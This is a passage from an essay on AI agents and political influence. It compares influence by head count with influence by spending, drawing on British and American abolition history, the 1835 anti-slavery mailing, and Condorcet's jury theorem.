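Suppose every message from an agent carried a label truthfully naming the agent's principal. (A label that said only "written by AI" would not be enough, since a thousand residents might each have used an assistant.) The councillor could then see that the thousand letters came from one company and treat them as one opinion. The letters would no longer misrepresent how many people hold the view, but the company would keep every advantage that didn't depend on that deception. It could still hold more conversations, search the planning documents more thoroughly, and file more appeals. It could also still pay real people to sign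 what its agents write, unless the label had to disclose the payment.

Labels therefore fully answer someone who objects only to deception, but they leave most of the problem unsolved for an egalitarian. This may be why disclosure is popular among people who agree on little else. New America notes that eight of the nine justices endorsed it in *Citizens United*, the 2010 decision that freed companies to spend on elections.

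### When the wrong pays for its own defence

Whether lorries may run at night depends largely on what people want. Dworkin calls such questions preference-sensitive. In his example, a community choosing between a baseball stadium and an ice hockey rink has reason to find out which one more people would use. Other questions are preference-insensitive. If most citizens approve of capital punishment, he writes, that is "in itself no argument" that it is right.

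Influence that follows spending poses a particular danger to moral change, because people who profit from a wrong can spend that money defending it. Its victims are often poor because of it, and some, such as animals or people not yet born, have no money or voice at all. Slavery is a good test case because its defenders were rich, its victims owned almost nothing, and the public argument over it lasted for decades.

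In Britain, the planters and merchants who profited from Caribbean slavery were known as the West India interest. Their London organisation raised money partly through a levy on imported produce, so sugar grown by enslaved people helped pay for the case against freeing them. In 1823 it set up a Literary Committee, which paid for pamphlets and supported friendly writers and periodicals. They argued that emancipation would ruin the colonies and that enslaved workers lived better than many British labourers. The spending both amplified this case and disguised its source, since readers of a friendly magazine usually had no way of knowing who had supported it.

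The abolitionists relied much more on numbers. In 1792 Parliament received 519 petitions against the slave trade with about 390,000 names, more than one for every ten adult men in Britain. The House of Commons voted 230 to 85 to end the trade gradually, but the House of Lords delayed the measure, and Britain did not abolish the trade until 1807. By then British ships had carried hundreds of thousands more people into slavery. In 1833 Parliament received more than 5,000 petitions to end slavery itself, with about 1.3 million signatures, and passed the Slavery Abolition Act that summer.

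The abolitionists' numbers only partly explain why they prevailed over opponents with money. They also had money, and in the early 1830s wealthy Quakers helped pay for travelling lecturers. At the end of 1831, tens of thousands of enslaved people in Jamaica rose up, which convinced many in Britain that slavery could not last. The Reform Act of 1832 removed many of the parliamentary seats that rich men could buy. Historians still disagree about how much each of these mattered, and about how much the decline of the sugar colonies contributed.

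The terms of the act also show how much power the owners kept. Parliament gave them £20 million in compensation, roughly 40% of the government's annual spending. It gave nothing to the 800,000 or so people they had enslaved, most of whom had to keep working for their former owners as "apprentices" until 1838.

### The Tappans and the 1835 mailing

American abolitionists also used money to reach people who did not want to hear their case. Arthur and Lewis Tappan, brothers who had made a fortune importing silk in New York, were among the main funders of the American Anti-Slavery Society. In 1835 the society planned to raise $30,000 for a campaign of mass printing and mailing. New steam-powered presses had made printing much cheaper, and the society produced about a million items that year. It mailed many of them to ministers, politicians and editors in the South who had never asked for them.

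Abolitionists were a small and widely hated minority, even in the North, where a mob had wrecked Lewis Tappan's house the year before. If influence had depended on how many white Americans held each view, hardly anyone would have heard from the abolitionists. The mailing was an early case of a few people with money using a new technology to address thousands of strangers at once, which AI agents now make cheap.

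It failed in its immediate aim, since few of the intended readers can have been persuaded. In July 1835 a mob in Charleston, South Carolina, broke into the post office and took the pamphlets, and the next night a large crowd watched them burn. The postmaster general, Amos Kendall, let southern postmasters refuse to deliver such material. President Andrew Jackson asked Congress to ban it from the southern mail, but Congress declined.

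The reaction helped the society in the North, where people who cared little about slavery were angry that a mob could decide what the post office delivered. The society had about 200 local branches in 1835 and about 1,000 two years later, though some of that growth was due to its travelling speakers rather than the mailing. The society also depended on the Tappans' money, and it lost much of its income when Arthur's firm failed in the financial panic of 1837.

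The case complicates the idea that human workers act as a check on powerful people. The workers who refused to cooperate in 1835 were postmasters blocking the abolitionists' pamphlets. Obedient agents would have delivered those pamphlets, but they would also have written the Literary Committee's. Agents that refused to help causes their developers thought dangerous might have been worse for abolition than obedient ones, because respectable people in 1835 believed the mailing would incite a massacre.

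### Whose heads a count includes

The claim that a head count would have defeated abolition assumes that only free people are counted. The US census of 1830 recorded about 315,000 enslaved people in South Carolina, 54% of its population of about 581,000. If everyone had had an equal say, slavery might have lost in the state where the crowd burned the pamphlets.

Nationally, enslaved people made up only about 16% of the population, so letting them vote would not have produced a majority by itself. But it would have forced politicians to bargain with them. John Stuart Mill argued that sharing power more widely makes decision-makers consider more people's interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* cites as evidence that Black Americans secured many more benefits from the state after they regained the right to vote in 1965.

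The remedy doesn't extend to victims who can't vote, speak or hire an agent, such as farm animals. They depend on people choosing to speak for them, whether influence follows head counts or spending. Suppose that 200 of the town's 200,000 adults think a local pig farm is cruel, and that the farm's owner spends $2 million defending it. If every adult has equal influence, the critics have 0.1% of the total. If influence is proportional to spending and each critic spends $20, they have 0.2%. One sympathetic millionaire who adds $1 million raises that to about a third. A minority this small may do better under spending than under a head count, but only if it finds a wealthy supporter.

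Cheaper agents help such a minority research and write its case, which used to require staff. They help much less with getting that case heard, because nearly all the cost of persuading people is the cost of reaching them.

### Why neither measure tracks moral truth

There is a mathematical reason to trust large numbers of people under certain conditions. The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that if each voter is more likely than not to identify the right answer, votes sincerely, and judges independently of the others, then the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. With 10,000 voters who each have a 51% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives 99.97%, which is too high for these numbers.)

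The same arithmetic is unforgiving when a condition fails.

| Voters | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 10,000 people, each 51% likely to be right | 98% |
| The same people, plus 300 fake votes for the wrong answer | 16% |
| 10,000 people, each 49% likely to be right | 2% |

The fake votes break the independence condition, because a single principal decides all 300 of them. The result in the last row could occur without fraud, through a shared prejudice or an open campaign that made each voter slightly more likely to be wrong. An honest campaign could also raise each voter's chance of being right from 49% to 51%, which is what the abolitionists hoped to do. Real voters are never fully independent, and critics of the theorem doubt that actual democracies meet its conditions. Many white voters profited from slavery or had grown up with it, so adding more of them would not have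 made the majority more likely to be right about it.

No comparable theorem applies to spending. Spending a second million dollars gives more weight to the spender's existing judgment, rather than adding a new one as a second voter could. How much people spend on a moral question depends on how much they own and how much they stand to gain or lose, neither of which reliably indicates who is right. The wrong side may even tend to spend more, since people who profit from a wrong usually stand to lose money if it ends, and its victims don't have that money to spend opposing it.

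A head count therefore goes wrong when most of the people counted share an error, or when the victims aren't counted. Letting influence follow spending fails when injustice is profitable, even if most people can see the injustice. Spending can help a true but unpopular view prevail over a mistaken majority, as the Tappans tried to do, but any rich person who is certain of being right can use it the same way, even if they are wrong.
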